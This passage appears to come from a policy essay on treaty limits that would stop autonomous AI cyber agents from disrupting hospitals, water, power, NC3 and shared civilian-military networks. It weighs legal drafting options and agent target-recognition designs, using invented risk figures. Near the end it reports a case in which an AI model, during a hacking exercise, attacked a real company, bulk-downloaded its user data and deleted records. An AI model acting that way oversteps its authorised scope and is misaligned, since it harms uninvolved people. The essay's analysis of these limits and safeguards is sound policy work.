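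The conditions for exchanging lists were unusually good. Each country has few nuclear sites, each had sites of its own to protect, and fallout could drift back across the border. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, but the exchanges continued despite mistrust about their accuracy. These conditions can't easily be reproduced for water systems. Capitol Technology University's *Food & Agriculture* puts the number of public drinking water systems in the United States alone at about 153,000. Two governments could exchange coordinates for a few dozen dangerous sites, such as large dams and nuclear plants, but a worldwide register of waterworks would be out of date before it was finished.

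A closed list of sectors also goes out of date, though more slowly. Negotiators who wrote one in 2015 might well have left out data centres, and adding them later would require every state's agreement again. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, a paper from the think tank interface, proposes that the thematic group on emerging threats spend its first two years on critical infrastructure protection. That would be enough time to draft a list, but perhaps not to get every state to agree to it.

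### Protecting functions

Drafters could instead protect the services that infrastructure provides to people. An autonomous agent would have to avoid disrupting drinking water, electricity, emergency medical care, everyday payments or voting, regardless of which machines those services depend on. The final words of norm 13(f), about services to the public, already suggest this approach, as does the EU's definition of critical infrastructure.

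In 2019 the US agency CISA drew up 55 "national critical functions", grouped under connecting, distributing, managing and supplying, which it uses to analyse domestic risk. The Congressional Research Service explains that a facility's importance varies with circumstances, so officials who look only at a fixed inventory of assets may miss what a service depends on in an emergency. CISA has not proposed the functions as limits on attacks.

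A limit on attacks would protect people more accurately if it were defined by functions rather than sectors. It would exclude the casino but still cover the water supply. It would also cover the engineering company's maintenance server from the earlier example if the utility could not run its pumps without it, even though no sector list would mention a private design firm.

The weakness is that an attacker has to know which systems depend on which others. In November 2006 an accidental failure in the German electricity grid, which the engineers who ran it had not foreseen, cut power to about 15 million households in some 20 countries. Several US states declined to nominate assets for the federal government's list because they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a system failing. If owners and governments cannot trace these connections in their own territory, a foreign intelligence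 service will often get them wrong, and so will an agent that has only just entered the network.

A line based on functions therefore still requires somebody to forecast consequences, which is part of the difficulty with harm-based lines. It also lets a careless service claim that it had no idea the server mattered. A test of foreseeable risk would rule out that excuse when the connection is obvious, but not when it is obscure.

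### Protecting a small core

The narrowest red line would cover only hospitals, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the basic systems of the internet. Some researchers who want limits on autonomous agents single out NC3, and health care has the widest support at the UN. In 2021 Kastelic also advised limiting critical infrastructure to what is truly vital to society, although Kastelic's reason was the cost of defending more.

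Wording already exists for the internet part. In November 2017, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and experts, proposed a norm to protect the internet's public core. Under the version in its 2019 final report, neither states nor anyone else should conduct or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the core's general availability or integrity. The commission defined the core as the systems that route and forward traffic, the systems that assign names and numbers to computers, the cryptography that establishes security and identity, and the physical cables and other media that carry the data.

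This norm is broader than 13(f) because it applies to companies and criminals as well as states and has no condition about international law. But the words "intentionally and substantially" also make it narrower. An agent that accidentally stopped a name server would not violate the norm, and neither would one that deliberately cut a small region's connection, such as Kiribati's cable, provided the internet in general kept working. A drafter who borrowed the commission's list of components would still need a different test of fault.

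Protecting only a small core of targets requires governments to give up relatively little. A fault in the internet's domain name system could hurt the attacker's own country, few intelligence services want responsibility for deaths in a hospital, and disrupting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could start a nuclear war. The main exception is spying. Services that tap undersea cables or watch a rival's nuclear forces would insist that the red line forbid only disruption.

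The short core leaves out electricity and water, as well as the town in the earlier example. States have attacked power and heating systems far more openly than anything in the core, so a red line limited to the core would mostly forbid what governments already avoid. It would still have some value for autonomous agents, which may reach a hospital by mistake. But it would achieve little for the effort of negotiating a new red line, and a government that signed it might claim to have dealt with the whole subject.

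### Does a published list guide attackers?

After the Geneva summit, critics on social media called Biden's document a target list, in posts that the conservative site BizPac Review (2021) collected. One asked whether there was any critical infrastructure Biden was willing to see hacked. The posts were partisan, but they raise two serious objections: attackers can use a list to choose targets, and they can read it as permission to strike everything else.

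The first objection was weak in this case. The document itself was not public, according to CPO Magazine, but the sectors were already well known because they came from a 2013 presidential directive (VOA, 2021). Even without a list, it is obvious that Americans depend on electricity.

A register of individual facilities is different, especially if it ranks them. The US government keeps a classified list of assets whose loss could cause a regional or national catastrophe. In May 2021 it had 1,404 entries, with 88 in the top category. An attacker who obtained the list would learn which of thousands of similar substations or chemical plants would cause the most damage if lost, which is hard to discover from outside. The government has also become more cautious about ordinary infrastructure data. In 2025 it closed a public service that offered maps and other details of facilities, and some users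 worried that this would make it harder for local emergency planners to prepare.

AI agents can scan large parts of the internet for exposed industrial equipment, so withholding a waterworks' name may not hide it for long. An unranked list of facilities is also less useful to attackers, who could use agents to compile a similar one. Information about which facilities other services depend on remains valuable to them, because scanning rarely reveals it.

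Some targets can be listed publicly without revealing anything sensitive. Hospitals have to be easy to find, and the companies that run the internet's naming system publish a great deal about it. No nuclear power will publish a map of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks, so a rule that protects NC3 will have to describe it in general terms. For facilities whose sensitivity falls between these cases, governments could exchange lists privately, as India and Pakistan do. But a company that wants to build the limits into a commercial agent could not use a private list, and a third country would not know what to avoid.

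Drafters can therefore safely publish types of facility, but should leave rankings and dependency maps out of any document that other states will see. Secrecy does not resolve the second objection, that a list invites attacks on everything not on it. The strength of that objection depends on how much the list omits.

### Six targets under the four drafts

The table shows whether each draft would forbid an autonomous agent from disrupting each of six systems in the United States. The closed list is the one with six sectors, and the functions are drinking water, electricity, emergency care, everyday payments and voting.

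| Target | Each state's own list | Closed list | Functions | Small core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes, if emergency care depends on the system | Yes |
| Casino | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payment clearing system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Municipal water plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Election registry | Yes | No | Yes, if the disruption could affect a vote | No |
| Cloud provider's billing system | Probably | No | Only if customers could lose a protected service | No |

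The drafts fully agree only on the hospital, though the functional draft may leave out a computer there that handles parking fees. The draft that uses the American list protects everything, which makes it the least selective of the four. It protects the casino even though SC CIC, a cyber security programme of the state of South Carolina, considers the commercial facilities sector less critical than others because an attack on it would do less harm to national security and public safety. If the casino were in France, the same draft would probably not cover it. An agent's operators would then have to know which country's law applied to each machine, and a hotel group that keeps its records in several countries might be protected in one but not another.

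A drawback of the small core is that it doesn't protect payment clearing systems, which are neither hospitals nor part of the internet's own infrastructure. Banks use these systems to settle what they owe one another, and if one stopped for several days, employers might be unable to pay wages. A drafter could add them to the core, but the same argument then applies to the electricity grid, and the core soon becomes a closed list.

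The drafts differ on elections for another reason. The National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists election security under the American government facilities sector, so the national list covers the voter registry all year. The closed list does not mention elections, although several states singled them out at the UN. Under the functional draft, timing matters. Locking officials out of the registry for an afternoon could keep people from voting if it happened just before polling day, but may affect nobody in a year without a vote. Deleting names months in advance could do as much harm if no one noticed. An operator would therefore have to know the electoral calendar of every country the agent might reach.

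The Colonial Pipeline attack suggests that billing systems need protection, even though they look like the easiest target to leave out. The ransomware reached the company's business computers, but there was no sign that it had reached the equipment that moves the fuel. Colonial shut the pipeline anyway as a precaution, reportedly in part because it could not bill its customers properly. If an attack on a cloud provider's billing system left the provider unable to tell who had paid, and it cut off hospitals as a result, the functional draft would cover the attack but the closed list would not, though few attackers would foresee the effect on hospitals.

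A workable red line would probably combine parts of several of these drafts. It could name types of facility that serve a vital function, such as hospitals, waterworks, electricity grids and payment clearing systems, along with NC3 and the public core. Attackers would then avoid most of the forecasting that a purely functional rule requires, and the casino would not be protected. Each state could also publicly declare a small, fixed number of additional systems, which would let Kiribati protect its cable but prevent any state from listing its entire economy. Systems like the billing system would still be left out, and a duty to check for foreseeable risks would only partly cover them.

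Electricity would be the hardest item to keep on that list, because several states have already attacked power grids or prepared to. If those states refused to sign a red line that included electricity, one that left it out but protected water and hospitals would probably still be worth having, since many states that want to keep the option of causing a blackout may have no comparable reason to attack a town's drinking water. But a long blackout also stops water pumps and uses up the fuel for hospitals' backup generators, so the drafters would need to make clear that an agent may not cut the power to a protected facility either.

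## Networks that civilians and armed forces share

The substation that powers a hospital often powers a military base as well. The base makes little difference to a rule that protects the hospital in peacetime, but in war its presence on the network can make the substation a lawful target. Norm 13(f) may then not prohibit an attack on the substation, because it covers only operations that breach international law.

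Suppose a substation carries 100 megawatts of electricity, 20 to an air base and 80 to a hospital and 60,000 homes. A foreign military has an AI agent in its control computers, and the agent could shut the substation down for six hours without breaking anything. Whether a red line should stop the agent depends on how the drafters treat the air base's 20 megawatts.

### How civilian networks come to serve armed forces

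Armed forces use civilian networks mainly because building their own would cost far more. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that 31 of the Defense Department's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on commercial grids for electricity. The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen wrote in 2010 that 98 per cent of US government communications travelled over networks that civilians own and operate. Both figures are old and cover only the United States.

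Civilians and armed forces also share satellites and ports. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commercial satellites carried roughly 80 per cent of the US military's satellite communications, and in 2022 Ukraine's forces shared Viasat's network with German wind turbines. The US government designates more than a dozen commercial ports as "strategic seaports", which have to make room for military cargo in an emergency and would load it with the same cranes that handle ordinary goods.

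Commercial clouds are the newest shared networks, and the hardest for outsiders to separate into military and civilian parts. In December 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Some military customers pay for separate facilities, but others rent ordinary capacity, and the provider's software may move their data between machines. An attacker who correctly identified a server as military could therefore hit a hospital's records by attacking it a day later.

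The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, warns in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) of a real risk that warring parties will regard technology companies' equipment and staff as military objectives. Zhou (2026) writes in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that attackers have already targeted such companies' infrastructure in recent wars.

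### When a shared facility becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict exists. Before then, no facility is a military objective, and a foreign state cannot justify blacking out 60,000 homes on the ground that the same network supplies the air base. The operation would have to be lawful under the ordinary rules on force, intervention and sovereignty.

In wartime, most of the relevant rules come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not, although they accept some of its rules as customary law.

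The first rule is distinction, which allows a warring party to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

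The substation's use probably meets the first part, since its electricity runs the base's radar and fuel pumps. Civilians take four-fifths of the power, but their share doesn't matter at this stage. The Protocol has no separate category for dual-use objects, so the substation is either a military objective or a civilian object.

The second part depends on details that an attacker may not know. A six-hour power cut may gain the attacker nothing if the base has generators that can run for a week, but the advantage is obvious if the radar has no backup and the cut coincides with an air raid. Zhou points out that not every military use of a civilian network turns it into a military objective.

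Tribunals have not set a high threshold for treating power facilities as lawful targets. In 2005 a claims commission ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, which was not yet in full operation. Most of its members found the station a lawful target, reasoning that power stations are usually important enough to a state's war effort to qualify. The United States goes further and includes objects that sustain a war economically, which could cover an oil terminal whose exports pay for the fighting.

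Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive, and the ratio of 80 megawatts to 20 does not settle it. Civilians would lose 360,000 household-hours of electricity in the shutdown, but the treaty refers to death, injury and damage, not inconvenience. A commander who knew that the hospital's generators worked might lawfully order the shutdown on a mild spring night, but the same order could be a war crime in a deep frost with the generators out of service.

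The attacker must also take precautions, including checking what the target is, choosing methods that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In the example, the base might have its own circuit breaker inside the substation. If the agent can open only that breaker, the base loses its 20 megawatts and the town keeps its 80. The attacker would have to do this, if feasible, instead of shutting down the whole substation. A bomb could not cut power to the base alone, so a careful cyber operation can be more humane.

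Some facilities have extra protection under the Protocol.

| Facility | Extra protection | When it ends or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical units | Warring parties must respect and protect them at all times | Someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and ignores a warning to stop |
| Drinking water installations | No attack intended to deny civilians water | They supply only armed forces or directly support military action; even then, an attack may not leave civilians so short of water that they have to move |
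| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | No attack that could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses, even if the site is a military objective | They give regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and no other feasible step would end it |
| Electricity substations | None | |

The rule on dams and nuclear power stations comes closest in existing law to a red line that covers lawful military objectives. However, it would not apply if an agent shut down a reactor safely, because no radiation would be released. The United States also does not accept the rule as binding on it.

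If the shutdown passes all these tests, it doesn't breach the law of armed conflict, and norm 13(f) gives the town very little protection. The one exception is a war of aggression. A state that starts one breaches the UN Charter, so its attack on the substation is arguably contrary to its obligations under international law, even if the substation is a military objective. But aggressors usually claim self-defence, and no court is likely to rule on that claim before the power is restored.

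The law can still restrain attacks on shared grids. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where an installation might have been a military objective. Those strikes lasted for months and caused physical destruction. A single shutdown that leaves the equipment intact raises the more basic question of whether the same rules apply at all.

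### Switching off, deleting, and knock-on harm

The main rules on distinction and proportionality restrict "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence. If disabling a substation by computer is not an attack, those rules would not prevent a military from blacking out the town, even if there were no air base there.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote for NATO's cyber research centre in Estonia, counts a cyber operation as an attack if its likely result is injury, death, damage or destruction. Most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage only if the repair required replacing physical parts. Israel's deputy attorney general took a similarly narrow view in 2020. But France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. The ICRC also counts disabling a system as an attack. Zhou warns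 that overly restrictive readings would give civilians less protection than the law intended.

All sides would call the shutdown an attack if the attacker expected patients to die. The dispute matters most when no one expects physical injury, and an attacker would normally say that about a temporary power cut. A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing "disrupt" instead of "attack" in the red line.

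Governments and scholars also disagree about whether the law of armed conflict protects data. Suppose the agent leaves the substation running but deletes the power company's customer records. Zhou notes that no treaty on that law mentions data. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that data is not an "object" because it is intangible, and Israel agrees that it is not. On that view, the rule against attacking civilian objects does not protect the records. France considers civilian content data protected. Hospital data is less disputed, since many accept that the special protection for medical services extends to the data they need.

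The third dispute is about which consequences an attacker must consider. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity grid, and the loss of power stopped water treatment and sewage pumping, which spread disease. According to the ICRC, attackers must consider all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect, including harm to people who rely on the facility for essential services. Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, commanders need not consider remote harms.

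In the substation example, both approaches would probably count a patient who dies when the hospital's generator fails. They might differ over a family that falls ill two weeks later because the power cut interrupted water treatment. This disagreement is more urgent with an autonomous agent, because somebody has to decide before launch which consequences would require the agent to stop.

The UN has done little to settle these disputes. Thirteen states, including Brazil, Germany and Senegal, made proposals in the UN Open-ended Working Group's *Application of international humanitarian law* (2024). But Gronke and Steinbrecher report that Cuba and Nicaragua shared Russia and China's reservations about applying that law to cyber operations. The group's final report in 2025 only recorded the law's application as a subject on which states had expressed views.

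In a separate process, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a more detailed draft on 1 April 2026 on how the law protects civilians from cyber operations in war. The ICRC's *Drawing humanity's red line* (2026) announces a conference in Jordan on 7 December at which states will make commitments on the laws of war. The ICRC has also asked members of the Global Mechanism to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities call for additional limits. Sponsors of a red line could use that request to raise their proposal, though the ICRC has not proposed a list of forbidden targets in the Global Mechanism.

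### Six remedies for the substation

The table applies six possible remedies to an autonomous agent that would shut down the whole substation for six hours. The substation and the limit of 10,000 household-hours are invented.

| Remedy | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that includes lawful military objectives | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Peacetime-only ban | Forbidden | Allowed if the law of armed conflict allows it |
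| Presumption that infrastructure is civilian | Forbidden, because only a war could rebut the presumption | Allowed once the attacker has evidence that the substation is a military objective, if the attack is also proportionate |
| Limit of 10,000 household-hours of lost power | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Separate power supply for the base | No new prohibition | Forbidden as an attack on a civilian object, if switching off counts as an attack |
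| Digital emblem | No new prohibition | No new prohibition; the emblem would mark the hospital's computers but not the substation |

#### A ban without a military exception

The first remedy is the simplest for engineers. The agent's instructions rule out attacking the substation whatever it supplies, so the agent never has to weigh disabling a radar against cutting power to a hospital. Governments will find this remedy harder to accept, because they would have to give up attacks that the law allows.

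Military planners can object that if agents may never disable a shared network, a state has an incentive to connect more of its forces to civilian networks. An air base planning to build its own power supply would do better to stay on a nearby town's substation. An enemy that obeyed the rule would lose an advantage to an opponent using civilians as cover. The enemy might instead bomb the substation, and replacing a wrecked transformer can take months.

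Protocol I already prohibits using civilians to shield military objectives and requires states, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from civilians. Armed forces have still become heavily dependent on civilian networks, so planners have good reason to doubt that these duties would stop them from sheltering military systems there.

Defenders of the ban can also point out that militaries already share networks extensively with civilians to save money. When nearly all of a military's most critical assets use the commercial grid, the ban cannot push many more onto it. But it could remove one of the few reasons to move those assets off the grid.

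A better reply is that the red line would ban only *autonomous* operations. An officer could still examine the evidence about the base, decide that the attack was lawful, and direct an operator to open the breaker. Sharing a network with the town would not make the base immune, and the attacker would not have to choose between an AI agent and a bomb. This reply holds only if human-directed operations remain useful. If defenders' AI systems come to block any attack that waits for approval, only autonomous attacks would work, and the objection would regain most of its force.

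Drafters could also let protection lapse after a warning, as it does for hospitals. This would deter a state from moving a command post into a waterworks. But a warning that an agent is about to disable a substation would prompt its operators to disconnect it, so attackers would rarely give one.

#### A peacetime ban

The redraft of norm 13(f) given earlier applies only in peacetime. This avoids the sheltering objection and fits the American reading of the norm, so it is probably the easiest version to negotiate. However, it stops protecting the town once war starts, when an attacker has the most reason to turn off the power.

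The start of a war is also hard to determine. The attack on Viasat came about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border. A government planning an invasion could shut down the substation first and then argue that the shutdown had begun the armed conflict. A drafter could prevent this by keeping the ban in force until the two states were already fighting by other means. The drafter should also state that the ban still protects countries outside the war, because a network that serves one side's army may cross their territory.

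#### A presumption and a limit

Protocol I already requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not contributing to military action. The US Defense Department adopted a broader presumption in 2023, when it revised its manual to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Under a presumption of civilian status, an AI agent would treat every power, water or telephone system as civilian unless an officer had recorded evidence to the contrary. In the example, a wiring diagram showing the line to the air base would be strong evidence against the presumption. The rule would be more useful at the next substation, which the agent discovers by itself and which nobody has checked. It protects against mistakes, but gives little help to civilians whose network does serve a base.

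A limit on lost public service protects those civilians more directly. Shutting down the whole substation exceeds the invented limit 36 times over, while opening only the base's breaker cuts no power to the town. The limit therefore encourages attackers to find the narrower option. On its own, it would allow an agent to cut off the base's power in peacetime, so drafters would need to combine it with a peacetime ban.

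A limit measured in household-hours depends on a forecast of the loss. Six hours is the attacker's estimate, and if a substation failed to restart, the town could be without power for days. The measure also doesn't account for who is in each home. A ten-minute cut to 60,000 homes would use up 10,000 household-hours, but could kill a patient on a home ventilator with a flat battery. A sensible limit would rule out any interruption to hospitals and set a separate allowance for other users. Even then, governments might treat the allowance as permission to use all of it.

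#### Separating the networks

The ICRC recommends physically or technically separating military from civilian infrastructure where feasible. If the air base had its own line from the national grid, the substation would supply only civilians and would no longer be a military objective. Existing law would then protect the substation in war, at least in the view of states that regard switching it off as an attack.

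Only the defending state can separate its military networks from civilian ones, and it may not want to. A dedicated military line costs money and shows an enemy what to hit. Separation is also easier for some networks than others. A cloud company can reserve a data centre for military customers, but a poor country with one undersea cable cannot easily buy a second one for its army.

A red line could give states a reason to separate their networks by offering the strongest protection to facilities that a government had publicly declared free of military users, and weaker protection to the rest. The town would then lose some protection if a base stayed on its substation, which would reverse the incentive to share networks that the sheltering objection describes. Governments could make false declarations, and rivals would want some way to challenge them. The town's residents would also bear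 the consequences of their armed forces' decision.

#### The digital emblem

A red cross on a roof shows pilots that a building is a protected hospital. Since 2020 the ICRC has worked with research institutions on an equivalent for computers. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC has settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, a cryptographic signature that others can verify but that is very hard to forge. Developers could make an AI agent check for the signature before issuing a command, which would be more reliable than having it guess from file names that it had reached a hospital.

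The emblem is still a prototype, which several national Red Cross societies have tested. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC opened a second phase of development, which is expected to take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the ICRC still has to work out who would certify that an organisation is entitled to use the emblem. The project has some international support. The organisers of China's Wuzhen internet summit selected it as an outstanding case in November, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

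Technical standards are at an early stage too. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has a working group on digital emblems. It was still drafting requirements in July 2026, as Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) show in *Digital Emblems*. Ermert's *DIEM* describes how a dispute over who should be able to use the emblems delayed the group's creation. Once the standards are ready, states would have to give the emblem legal force, either by amending an annex to Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol. The annex already defines a signal that is not a painted emblem, the flashing blue light that states introduced in the 1970s to identify medical aircraft at night.

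Critics fear that the emblem would point attackers to poorly defended targets, or that militaries would put it on their own servers, according to SecurityWeek. The ICRC concluded that the benefits outweighed these risks. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people may have had the same fear about marking ambulances in 1864, but that the marking protected them. That precedent gives some reason to expect that soldiers who want to obey the law will respect the emblem, but a ransomware gang may see a marked hospital as a target that is likely to pay.

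The emblem would certify Red Cross organisations and medical services, so it could not protect the substation. *Digital Emblems*, the charter of the IETF working group, also mentions the Blue Shield, which marks cultural property, and emblems that other agreements or standards define. States could in principle use the same technology to mark waterworks or civilian substations covered by a red line, but they would first have to agree on whether a substation that serves an air base may carry the mark.

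#### Choosing among them

For a line that applies only to autonomous operations, the ban without a military exception is the best of the six. In wartime, it in effect requires a person to decide whether to disable the substation, and that person must still obey the law of armed conflict. States that reject this could accept the peacetime ban and add the presumption for wartime. Separation and the emblem would help under either version, but they take years and depend on the state that owns the network.

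### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems need protection because an attack on them could start a nuclear exchange, whereas hospitals need it because civilians depend on them. NC3 systems are plainly military objectives in war, so it would be absurd to presume that they are civilian. A ban that applied only in peacetime would end just when the danger of a nuclear exchange was greatest, so only a ban that covers lawful military objectives would work.

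Drafters would first need to agree on what nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. The American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces. If two governments promised not to disrupt each other's NC3, they could disagree about whether a radar station was included.

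Shared systems make the boundary even less clear. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in 2018 that nuclear and conventional systems have become entangled. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and some communications satellites carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might disable such a satellite to win a conventional battle, but the United States could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

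Shutting down the substation could create this danger. If the air base housed nuclear bombers, or the substation also powered an early-warning radar, a shutdown meant to ground fighter jets for six hours could look like the start of an attempt to destroy the country's nuclear forces. The attacker might not know about the radar, and the victim would have little time to find out what the attacker intended. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems.

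Warning systems can also fail without an attack. In 1983 a Soviet system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles, but a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger of relying on insufficiently tested automation. An agent that disrupted a warning system during a crisis would make a similar judgement harder, because the officer could no longer assume that an odd signal was an accident.

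If a rule names only NC3, an attacker would have to guess which shared systems it covers. If governments could declare which systems it covers, one might protect its conventional forces by claiming that all its military satellites carry nuclear orders. Drafters could limit that abuse by naming a few types of system that rivals can already identify, such as early-warning satellites and large warning radars. They could also ban autonomous disruption of the remaining shared links where the attacker knows or should suspect a nuclear role.

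The sheltering objection has some force here, because the ban would also cover ordinary military traffic routed over nuclear links. But that traffic would make the links a more attractive target for an enemy willing to break the ban or to attack with a person in charge. A nuclear power that wants to keep control of its weapons in a war therefore has a strong reason of its own to keep the traffic separate, if it can afford to.

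A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a precedent for dealing with the cases that a ban would miss. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications if it could create a risk of nuclear war. An updated version could require a state to report its own agent as soon as it learned that the agent had reached such a system, since admitting to the operation would harm the state far less than a false nuclear alarm.

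## Whether an autonomous agent can recognise a protected target

An intelligence service that forbids its AI agents to disrupt water systems still depends on each agent to notice when it has reached one. When the agent in the water utility example crosses the maintenance connection, it finds an address, some software and some files. From these it has to work out who owns the system and what would happen if it stopped.

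### Clues to a system's owner and function

| Clue | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Address record | Which organisation registered an internet address | A hospital that rents cloud space appears under the cloud company's name, and a record may be years out of date |
| Certificate | The name that a computer uses to prove its identity online | It may cover many customers of one hosting company, and a name need not reveal what its owner does |
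| Device type | What kind of equipment is present, such as an industrial controller | The same controller can run a town's pumps or a brewery's |
| Documents | What the system does and who relies on it | Old copies stay on contractors' machines, and defenders can plant false ones |

Outsourcing causes much of the difficulty in recognising a protected target because it separates a system's owner from the people who depend on it. A hospital may keep its patient records with one company and its appointment system with another. An agent that looked up either system's network address would find a technology company and might conclude that no hospital was involved.

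Some defenders also run decoys, such as a fake waterworks, to attract and study hackers. An agent does no harm by avoiding a decoy, but if it expects decoys, it may mistake a real waterworks for one. The rules of *ATOBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents cope with false evidence from a target, require agents to treat every page, comment and document as untrusted. This makes an agent harder to fool, but also gives it a reason to disregard a genuine notice that it has entered a hospital's network.

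An agent can recognise that a target is real and still wrongly conclude that attacking it is allowed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of a hacking exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but treated it as a legitimate target because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. In four runs of the exercise, it downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

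### A list of forbidden targets

With a forbidden list, the agent may act on any system that it does not recognise as protected. This slows the operation little, since the agent does the checking itself, and it lets the agent pursue targets that nobody knew about before launch. But whenever the agent fails to recognise a protected system, it could attack that system.

Suppose an agent can reach 10,000 systems, of which 200 are protected. It recognises 95 per cent of the protected systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. All figures in this example are invented.

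| | Flagged as protected | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not protected | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

If the agent picks 50 of the 9,320 unflagged systems at random and acts on them, each of the ten protected systems that it missed has a 50 in 9,320 chance of being among them. The chance of hitting at least one is 1 − (1 − 50/9,320)^10, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 64 per cent without any check.

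A service might accept a 5 per cent risk in one campaign, but over 20 campaigns on similar networks, the chance of hitting at least one protected system is 1 − 0.948^20, or about two in three. To keep the risk across all 20 at 5 per cent, the agent would have to miss only about one protected system in 400, instead of one in 20.

Nearly three-quarters of the systems that the agent flags as protected are false alarms, and the service loses access to all 490 of them. The service could recover some by making the agent less cautious, but the agent would then miss more protected systems.

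Real agents tend to go where a password works rather than choosing at random. A small waterworks may be both easier to enter than a large power company and harder to identify, so the risk could be higher than calculated. An agent with a narrow mission might run a lower risk because it has no reason to touch most of what it can reach.

### A list of permitted targets

With a permitted list, the agent may act only on systems that people cleared before launch and must stop at anything else, including systems it cannot identify. Security testers already work this way. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which agents looked for weaknesses in a university's network. Their instructions listed twelve ranges of addresses, with room for nearly 8,000 machines, and forbade access to any others. The university could identify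 its own addresses, but a foreign intelligence service has to compile its list from outside the network.

Suppose that before launch, analysts check some of the 9,320 unflagged systems against company registers and other sources that the agent did not have, and list 50 that pass. The analysts make errors at the same rates as the agent. If they checked all 9,320, both checks would miss an average of only 0.5 protected systems. The chance of hitting a protected system falls from about 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent in a single campaign, and from two in three to about one in 18 over 20 campaigns.

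The second check reduces the risk because it is independent. If the analysts relied on the same outdated address record as the agent, they would wrongly clear the same protected systems, and the risk would stay close to two in three.

The analysts would need to examine about 53 systems to find 50 that pass. At two hours each, this would take one person nearly three working weeks. After that the agent can work at full speed, but it can't use a promising password to get into a machine that nobody has vetted. This is a serious loss for a spy agency, which often doesn't know where the information it wants is stored.

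A permitted list also does not prevent spillover. An agent can act on the right machine and still disrupt a hospital that depends on it. Suppose that one in every 100 permitted systems supports a protected service without the analysts knowing. An agent that disabled all 50 in a single campaign would have about a 40 per cent chance of disrupting at least one such service. With these figures, hidden connections are a far greater danger than mistaken identity. Software that copies itself, as NotPetya did, can also spread to systems outside the list. A drafter would therefore have to combine the list with a ban on self-copying and a limit on what the agent may do to a permitted system.

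### Human approval before any effect

Under this design the agent may explore freely, but it has to ask an officer before it changes, deletes or switches off anything. It can reach more systems than an agent limited to a permitted list, but it acts more slowly because it has to wait for approval. If each review takes 20 minutes, a campaign of 50 actions takes about 17 hours of an officer's time, and 20 such campaigns take more than eight working weeks. A service that wanted to hit many networks at once would have to hire more officers or let them approve requests without reading them.

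An officer who caught 95 per cent of the agent's mistakes would reduce the risk about as much as the analysts do. But the officer is in a worse position to catch them, because analysts have time to consult outside sources, whereas the officer mostly sees what the agent found and how the agent describes it. The agent should also ask for approval before it probes an old industrial controller, because scanning alone can crash one.

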